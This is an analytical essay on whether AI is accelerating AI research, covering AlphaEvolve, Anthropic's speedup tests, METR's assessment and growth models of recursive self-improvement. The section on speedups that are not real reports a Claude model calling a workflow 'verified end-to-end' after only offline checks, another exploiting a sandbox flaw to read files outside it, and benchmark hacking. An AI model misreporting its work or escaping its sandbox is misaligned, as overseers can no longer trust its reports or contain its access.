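AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many quick suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to make occasional better ones. It runs easier tests first and gives harder ones only to promising programs. A wrong suggestion does little harm because every suggestion has to run and score well. This requirement also rules out problems whose solutions only a person can judge, since nobody can write a scoring function for them.

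AlphaEvolve found better solutions when it used better language models, so improving Gemini also makes AlphaEvolve better at improving Gemini. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also improve the mechanism behind their improvements. AlphaEvolve meets this stricter standard only in a small way. Its language model can suggest changes to its own instructions, which evolve in a separate database, but people designed the rest of the search procedure, and it stays fixed.

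### Google's own computers

One of AlphaEvolve's first jobs was to assign work to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if it has processors to spare. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, then:

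score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory evenly. Novikov and colleagues developed the formula on a simulator with past workloads, tested it on more recent ones, and measured its effect again after Google deployed it everywhere. On average, it recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres.

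AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and it cuts each large multiplication into blocks. The best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory, among other things, and Google's experts had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve wrote new rules that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real users, gave AlphaEvolve half of the shapes to work on, and tested its rules on the other half.

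People often quote the 23% as if it applied to the whole training run. The two figures fit together if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, when a part that takes a share p of the time becomes 1.23 times as fast:

time saved = p × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23) = 0.19 × p

A 1% saving implies that the kernel took about 5.3% of the total time, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved no more than that.

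At the usual estimate of threefold software progress a year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. A training run that uses 40% of its chips' peak performance could become at most 2.5 times faster through better use of those chips, which is equivalent to about 90 successive 1% savings. But AlphaEvolve took only days to do work that would have taken engineers several months, according to the paper, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025). A company that ran many such searches could achieve much of the 2.5-fold gain in a few years, if it kept finding kernels with as much room for improvement.

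The largest percentage speedup was to FlashAttention, a kernel that computes attention block by block. AlphaEvolve made this kernel 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement) for one model that Google runs at scale on GPUs, and sped up the steps just before and after it by 15%. It edited code that a compiler had already optimised and engineers rarely touch. Each version had to match the original program's output on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final one was correct for all inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't report a speedup for the whole model, which spends only part of its time on attention.

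In the fourth job, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs), but this produced no gain by itself because standard design software independently found the same waste.

### A year later

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* update (May 2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the AlphaEvolve system to design the next generation of TPUs, and that one circuit it proposed has gone into the silicon. The system also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced the amount of data written to storage, relative to the amount in the original request, by 20%.

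Some companies outside Google report much larger gains from AlphaEvolve. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, made its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run. Google, which sells AlphaEvolve to these companies, does not describe the code they started from. The gains were most likely larger because this code had been tuned less than Gemini's.

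### A small training run, 70 times faster

Anthropic's system cards, which report on each new model's abilities and risks, used to include a test of how much Claude can speed up the training of a small model. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives average scores over roughly 30 attempts per Claude model. The score for each attempt is the original training time divided by the shortest time Claude achieved while passing all the correctness tests.

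| Claude model | Speedup as first published | Speedup when re-run in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 35.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | none | 32.6 |
| Mythos 5 | none | 69.6 |

Anthropic re-ran the test because the earlier measurements were faulty. Training time depends on the type of main processor in the machine, which Anthropic had not kept the same across runs. When every run used the same type, most scores rose, by as much as 59% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also printed a wrong score for that model, 16.5 instead of 22.3. The company has reported speedups of 42, 52 and 61 for Mythos Preview at different times. The processor problem makes small differences between models unreliable, but it can't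 explain a rise from fourfold to 70-fold in about a year.

The test measures persistence as well as skill. Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. It typically made one round of follow-up changes, judged the result good enough and stopped.

Such a large speedup again suggests that the original code used very little of the processor's peak speed, so Mythos 5 could not make Anthropic's own training 70 times faster in the same way.

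A 70-fold speedup is also hard to translate into hours of human work, because Anthropic gives no human equivalent beyond fourfold. For a related test, in which the model speeds up a single kernel, Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour of human effort, 200-fold with eight hours and 300-fold with 40 hours, so going from 200-fold to 300-fold takes a person another 32 hours. Mythos 5's best attempt on this test reached 431-fold.

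By September 2026, recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of these tests, and Anthropic did not run the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Racing to train GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) examines records set by people, which together made training 31 times faster, and sorts them by how deep an idea each one needed. Shallow changes, such as a new setting or an upgraded library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise to adapt, together made training about 21 times faster. If the gains multiply, as speedups normally do, deeper ideas made it only another 1.5 times faster.

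One record gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released attention library. An early record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into adjustments to the weights). METR classified Muon as a breakthrough. Two later records introduced new designs for parts of the network, so not all the deep ideas came early. Still, an AI system that could find only shallow and moderate improvements could in principle have made most of the progress that people made.

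In 2025, AI systems could not yet do that reliably. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and Jiang, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 19 of the records. Each agent received the program behind the previous record and, in some trials, hints about the improvement, ranging from pseudocode to a text like a research paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. According to a summary of the paper, the best agents recovered less than half of the human speedup.

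Agents have since begun improving the training program without a known answer to copy. By February 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard, *Training Speed Optimization on NanoGPT Speedrun (record)*, listed three AI systems, Aster, Hiverge and Locus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes METR's findings from a version of the speedrun with a limited budget. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, a result METR called "particularly impressive". But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level in tests of open-ended research and conceptual argument, which require more judgement.

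Andrej Karpathy, who built nanochat, used AI in 2026 to run experiments that improve an AI system step by step. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists this work among the "minor examples" of partly automated AI research. The list goes back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisers, and includes a 2022 project that used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices.

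### Code, recipes and algorithms

Most of the efficiency gains found by AI systems, at least among those with published figures, are faster programs that do the same job in less time. Fewer are better training recipes, which produce a better model from the same computation, or new algorithms, which solve a problem by a different method.

| Improvement | Kind | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling at Google | code efficiency | 0.7% of computing resources |
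| Gemini kernel | code efficiency | 1% of training time |
| FlashAttention for one model | code efficiency | 32% |
| Anthropic's small training run | probably code efficiency | up to 70-fold |
| Klarna's model | code, probably also recipe | 2-fold |
| Network for electricity grids | better model | workable solutions up from 14% to 88% |
| Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices | new algorithm | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |

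Klarna's gain probably involved the recipe, because the model's quality also improved and faster code alone would not have changed that. The neural network trained at Google finds ways to run an electricity grid within its physical limits. After AlphaEvolve worked on it, the share of cases in which the network found workable solutions rose from 14% to over 88%, which hardware savings could not have achieved.

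AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithm is the first to improve on Volker Strassen's 1969 method for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found it by rewriting a program that learns such algorithms much as a neural network learns from data. Over 15 successive edits, it changed the program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error. These are changes to a training recipe, although the program was tiny. The algorithm saves one multiplication in 49, or about 2%. AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel without this algorithm, by changing only the block sizes.

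AI systems have found more than hardware savings, but for large language models, the gains with firm numbers are all in code efficiency. The bounded-speedup view predicts this pattern, but the choice of tasks would also produce it. A computer can quickly check that a faster kernel gives the same answers as the old one, while checking a new training recipe requires training a model with it. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so searching through thousands of recipes at full size would take too much compute.

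Companies also have reasons to keep better training recipes secret. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve has advanced the building blocks of neural networks and the generation of synthetic data, but gives no figures for either. In a note on measuring AI's contributions to AI research, METR (2026) warns that published reports lean towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. The table therefore shows gains that AI systems can find, but is a poor guide to how often they succeed.

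### Speedups that are not real

A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will also keep those that score well for the wrong reason. A program might skip work that the correctness tests don't cover, or perform well only on the test inputs. Human competitors also produce programs like these. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the NanoGPT speedrun "suffers from benchmark hacking".

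The AlphaEvolve results from Google's data centres are fairly safe from this problem. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that Google's software has already found can run the job, and the new block sizes don't change the mathematics of the multiplication. Google also measured the scheduling gain in everyday use, which would have exposed a trick that worked only in the simulator. Anthropic's speedups come from a test environment, so they depend more on how good the correctness tests are.

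An AI system's own account of its success is weaker evidence still. In one case at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 described a rebuilt workflow as "verified end-to-end" after only offline checks, and the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment it was working in) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a model that can read such files might also find the answers to a test, so whoever reports a speedup needs to measure it independently.

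### From small models to large ones

The optimiser Muon is good evidence that a discovery on a small model can carry over to a large one. It began in the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. People invented Muon, but an optimiser found by an AI system could spread in the same way.

Other discoveries stop working at larger scales. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide by a team that trains open models, warns that promising results from small experiments sometimes don't carry over to larger ones. The reverse error, overlooking an improvement that helps mainly at scale, may be more serious. The Transformer and multi-query attention were improvements of this kind, and the speedrun can't reveal others like them because every model in it is the same small size. An AI system that searched only among tiny models could miss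 such ideas too.

A company could partly address this problem by testing ideas in stages, as AlphaEvolve does. AI systems could try thousands of changes on tiny models, move the best few hundred to medium-sized ones, and compare how each change performs as the models grow. The company could then spot an idea that gains 1% at the smallest size and 5% at the next before paying for a full training run. The search would still discard ideas that do harm at small sizes and help only at very large ones.

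## Has AI research as a whole sped up?

AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this cut training time by only 1%. Similarly, when people at an AI company write code faster, their research may speed up by less, and their models' rate of improvement by less still.

Coding speed is the amount of working software an engineer produces in a day. Companies measure it by counting lines of code or timing a task. Research speed is how quickly a researcher gets from a question to a useful answer, which also takes reading, choosing experiments, waiting for results and arguing about them. Logs don't record this, so the evidence comes from surveys and from trials that time people with and without AI. Growth in capability is how quickly the models improve, as measured by benchmark scores. It depends on computing power as well as on researchers. In *AI is already massively speeding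 up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time, because they also had to wait for factories to produce uranium and plutonium.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. The amount had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines of code does not measure their quality.

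Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure is still informative. Kwa wrote that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

It isn't obvious why eight times the code should mean even twice the research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and AI made that half eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, the same mix of work would take 56% of the time, a 1.8-fold gain. But then the amount of code would also rise only 1.8-fold, and at Anthropic it rose eightfold. Researchers must therefore be getting far more of everything done, or writing much more code for each idea, such as tests, tools and extra experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. A common way to model the second case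 is a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies research output by 8^s, where s is the share of the job that was coding. That is a factor of 2 if coding was a third of the job and 2.8 if it was half. The estimate depends heavily on how much each line of code accomplishes. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same work, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the gain for a researcher who spent a third of the week coding falls to a factor of 1.6.

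Google has similar coding figures. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025, and later 75%. One complex code migration went six times faster than it would have a year earlier. These figures don't show that Google's models were improving faster.

### How well people judge their own speed

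People can badly misjudge how fast they work, so asking researchers is the simplest way to measure research speed but not a reliable one. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers were 19% slower with AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

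The tools have improved much since then, but the trial has become harder to repeat. When METR (2026) ran a new version, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so their absence makes the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers running several AI agents at once. METR called the new data an unreliable signal, but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

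An accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up tasks can still misstate how much it helps. A METR survey (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning what the person's team or managers would find worthwhile. If a researcher asks Claude for 20 charts that would have taken a week to draw by hand, Claude has saved a week by the speed measure. But without Claude, the researcher would have drawn only two of them and been nearly as well informed. Speed can also understate the benefit, for example when AI makes a more valuable project possible.

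Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and wrote that the survey offered little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report considered only full automation, when a large speedup could arrive well before that. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

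Later that year, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defined what such a claim would have to mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having none but with every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt called this fourfold "serial labor acceleration", thought it very unlikely, and guessed with low confidence that the actual figure was about 1.55.

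By November 2026, staff at Anthropic were informally reporting a 12-fold gain from its internal models. If employees exaggerate by about the same proportion each time, the rise from 4-fold to 12-fold would still indicate real acceleration. But this holds only if similar people were asked similar questions, and an informal poll gives little assurance that they were.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

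The best evidence on growth in capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). From mid-August to late October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of those who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

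This judgement is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure is lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

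METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Most of the argument for the 80% figure is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. This reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know what works in training, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

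There are some reasons to trust that judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

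The assessors found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". The twofold rate comes mostly from people and AI systems working together.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, but the company described it differently in public. In August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

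A difference of 0.03 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The threshold is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic filed to go public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

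### A jump or a steeper slope

A few unusually good models can make a trend look steeper. Claude Mythos scored far above its predecessors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. One unusually large model could produce such a jump without any speedup in research. But METR's chart also includes unreleased models, which kept improving quickly after Mythos, so a single jump no longer fits the data.

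In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways and found that a combination of a jump at Mythos and subsequent growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate still fits quite well. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models seem to be earlier or later versions of public ones, with scores less than two points apart. Such pairs add dots to the chart but little independent evidence.

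| Estimate of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, Anthropic's models, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR, from an indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

The first four rows use much of the same data, so their agreement that the factor exceeds 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, nobody who has analysed the full chart has found a good fit without acceleration. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected overall progress in 2026 to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

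Capability can also grow faster for reasons that have little to do with AI helping researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of the four measures had accelerated by April 2026, and attributed this to reasoning models. People invented reasoning models, and the first arrived in September 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival cannot easily explain a further speedup after October 2025. But companies kept increasing their effort on reinforcement learning afterwards, and that effort may have been unusually productive.

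Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that some of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier in this way, but finds this less reassuring than it sounds. If AI assistance contributed little, the same research effort must have produced more improvement than anyone expected, which would also strengthen a feedback loop once AI systems do the research.

### How much faster are the researchers?

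Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the models are improving twice as fast, the researchers must have sped up by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and that software efficiency grows three- to tenfold, or 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. On the higher software estimate, effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. Doubling that rate to 3.4 without faster growth in training computation requires 2.7 from software instead of 1, so software has to improve 2.7 times as fast. On the lower software estimate, it has to improve about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra uses somewhat different assumptions to get a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and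 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so their own speed is only one input to software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of software progress = √(labour × computation for experiments)

With computation held fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the company needs more labour to keep up the new pace. This means each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, which is more than the company would get by employing ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

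Cotra notes that the figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. I give this little weight because both numbers are so uncertain. Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. If capabilities grew only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's comparison with all developers, the same steps with Epoch AI's figures would imply about three to four times the labour, instead of 7 to 12 times. The conclusion that researchers are several times faster therefore depends heavily on which line one draws through the benchmark scores.

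It also depends on the company not having used many more chips for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did use many more. If AI lets researchers test three times as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them three times the computing power, because otherwise the ideas have to wait. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but that doesn't include the chips used for experiments.

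Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation for experiments^0.45

If both inputs triple, progress also triples in speed, and the researchers have sped up threefold rather than seven- or ninefold. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that share by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

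For the past year, AI can fairly be said to have caused the rest too, since Anthropic would not have bought or reassigned the chips if AI had not made them more useful. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because a company can move chips from other work to experiments only until it runs out of other work. Tadepalli's objection also weakens Davidson's use of the twofold speedup as evidence that more labour can help without more computing power. If experiments also received more chips, the past year was a poor test of that claim.

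### Well-specified tasks

METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear answers, but research also involves many without them. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on a wider range of tasks. METR has long rated models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long humans take to do them. In earlier results, this length doubled about every four months. The new tests added far longer tasks and some that require judgement.

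Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI progress remained exponential on checkable tasks, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is a large part of its researchers' work, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

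Tasks that a computer can grade are the easiest both to train on and to build benchmarks from, so a doubled rate on an index made up mostly of such tasks may overstate how fast models are gaining the abilities that researchers still have to supply. This does not cast doubt on the speedup at Anthropic, because its researchers can choose the direction themselves and give Claude the parts with clear answers, and training a model involves many such parts.

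### Google DeepMind's steady line

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

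In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

These two statements may both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a company normally needs more and more research effort to keep its rate of progress constant. AI could supply much of that extra effort and be a major factor in every new model while the index kept rising at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or used "recursive self-improvement" in its broadest sense. An interview about a company's successes is also weaker evidence than a measured index.

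The 88% measures autonomy, so it does not conflict with METR's findings either. Steering can mean writing half the code, or typing two sentences and approving the result, and these speed up a researcher's work by very different amounts. METR found that AI at Anthropic, too, made few important contributions without people, yet estimated that the rate of progress there had doubled.

The two indices are harder to reconcile. Google DeepMind's index kept rising at its old rate, while the rate for Anthropic's nearly doubled. This may reflect a real difference between the companies, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit with Anthropic having sped up more than the others. The two companies have different staff, chips and coding tools. Google's engineers mostly use Gemini for coding, though some at Google DeepMind may use Anthropic's Claude Code. The difference may instead come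 from the measurements, because the companies built their indices from different tests, and progress that is steady on one scale can appear to speed up or slow down on another.

My best guess is that AI research at Anthropic has sped up substantially, by a factor that could easily be 1.4 or 2. There is no good evidence yet of a similar change across the industry. The share of new code written by AI at Google tripled, but Google DeepMind's capability index did not start rising faster, which is a reason to be wary of inferring progress from code.

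### What outsiders would need to see

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to find out whether language models had raised the rate of discovery (*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, METR *Notes*). Researchers can study these records without a company's permission, and the records avoid the problem of self-reports because others can check a software flaw or a theorem. But the number of discoveries also rises when more people look for them or when a field becomes fashionable. And a burst of theorems would show that AI speeds up mathematics, but not that it speeds up AI research, where people have to wait for training runs.

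Outsiders would need figures that only Anthropic has to settle the argument about the company. They could test Tadepalli's objection directly if they knew the yearly growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. Estimates of algorithmic progress, measured on the same scale before and after October 2025, would replace the first step of Cotra's calculation, and records of how long projects wait for chips would help with the second. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

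The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full assessment, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators would still have only one company's data. To compare Anthropic with Google DeepMind, both companies would have to test their models on the same tasks, including some that neither had used in training, and count the computation used in experiments the same way.

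## When would self-improvement accelerate, and when would it fade?

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. That pace could still level off, fall back or keep climbing, depending on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

Imagine a loop in which the first round doubles a system's efficiency and each later round yields half as many doublings as the one before. The total is then

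1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 doublings

Suppose the first round of self-improvement doubles efficiency, and each later round multiplies it by the square root of the previous round's gain. Efficiency then rises to 2 times its starting value, then 2.8, then 3.4, and never passes 4, which illustrates the bounded-speedup view. The 25-fold limit on savings from utilisation, precision and sparsity would fit the same pattern if the first round yielded a fivefold gain, the second a gain of √5 (about 2.2-fold), and so on.

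The result depends heavily on the yield halving each round. If each round instead yielded 90% as many doublings as the last, the total would be ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold. If the rounds yielded 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 doublings and so on, the total would have no limit, though it would take more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten doublings. The loop therefore fades only if the yield falls fast enough, and anyone who expects it to fade needs a reason to think the yield will fall that fast.

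### The standard research model

Ideas get harder to find, which gives economists a general reason to expect research to yield less over time. But when AI does the research, better software also lets the same chips run more researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these two effects in a toy example. A stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two researchers.

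If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the staff doubles every time. But if the next doubling takes only three papers instead, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

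The usual equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. If S is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour, then

growth rate of S = c × L^λ ÷ S^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the gain from parallel effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software doubles, the growth rate that a given staff can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. The constant c covers everything else, including the number of chips.

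Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. The equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. People usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β

The return to software research is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If it is above 1, self-improvement accelerates. If it is exactly 1, software efficiency grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last.

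Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 0.67 |
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Months for successive doublings | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, … | 12, 17, 24, 34, … |
| Time to a 25-fold gain | 33 months | 9.7 years |
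| Time to ten doublings (1,024-fold) | 40 months | 75 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to about 41 months. The first ten doublings take almost 40 of those months, and the next ten take a little over five weeks. By month 41, the equation gives an infinite S, so it must stop describing reality before then.

### A loop can slow down without stopping

In the table's fading case, S grows with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential but has no upper limit. By contrast, the loop that halves its yield each round can never get past a factor of four. The research model has a ceiling only if r falls to zero as software approaches the best that is possible on the given chips.

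People who hold the bounded-speedup view often claim both that waste is finite, which is about a ceiling, and that improvements get harder to find, which is about r. Either claim could be true without the other. With r = 2 and a ceiling of 25, progress would accelerate for 33 months and then stop. The same gain would take almost ten years with r = 0.67 and no ceiling, but progress would continue afterward.

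Self-improvement can be fast even as it fades. Suppose r is 0.7 and full automation shortens the first doubling to a month. Forethought calculates that each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together they produce a 32-fold gain in ten months, more than the combined saving from utilisation, precision and sparsity.

### Estimating r from the past

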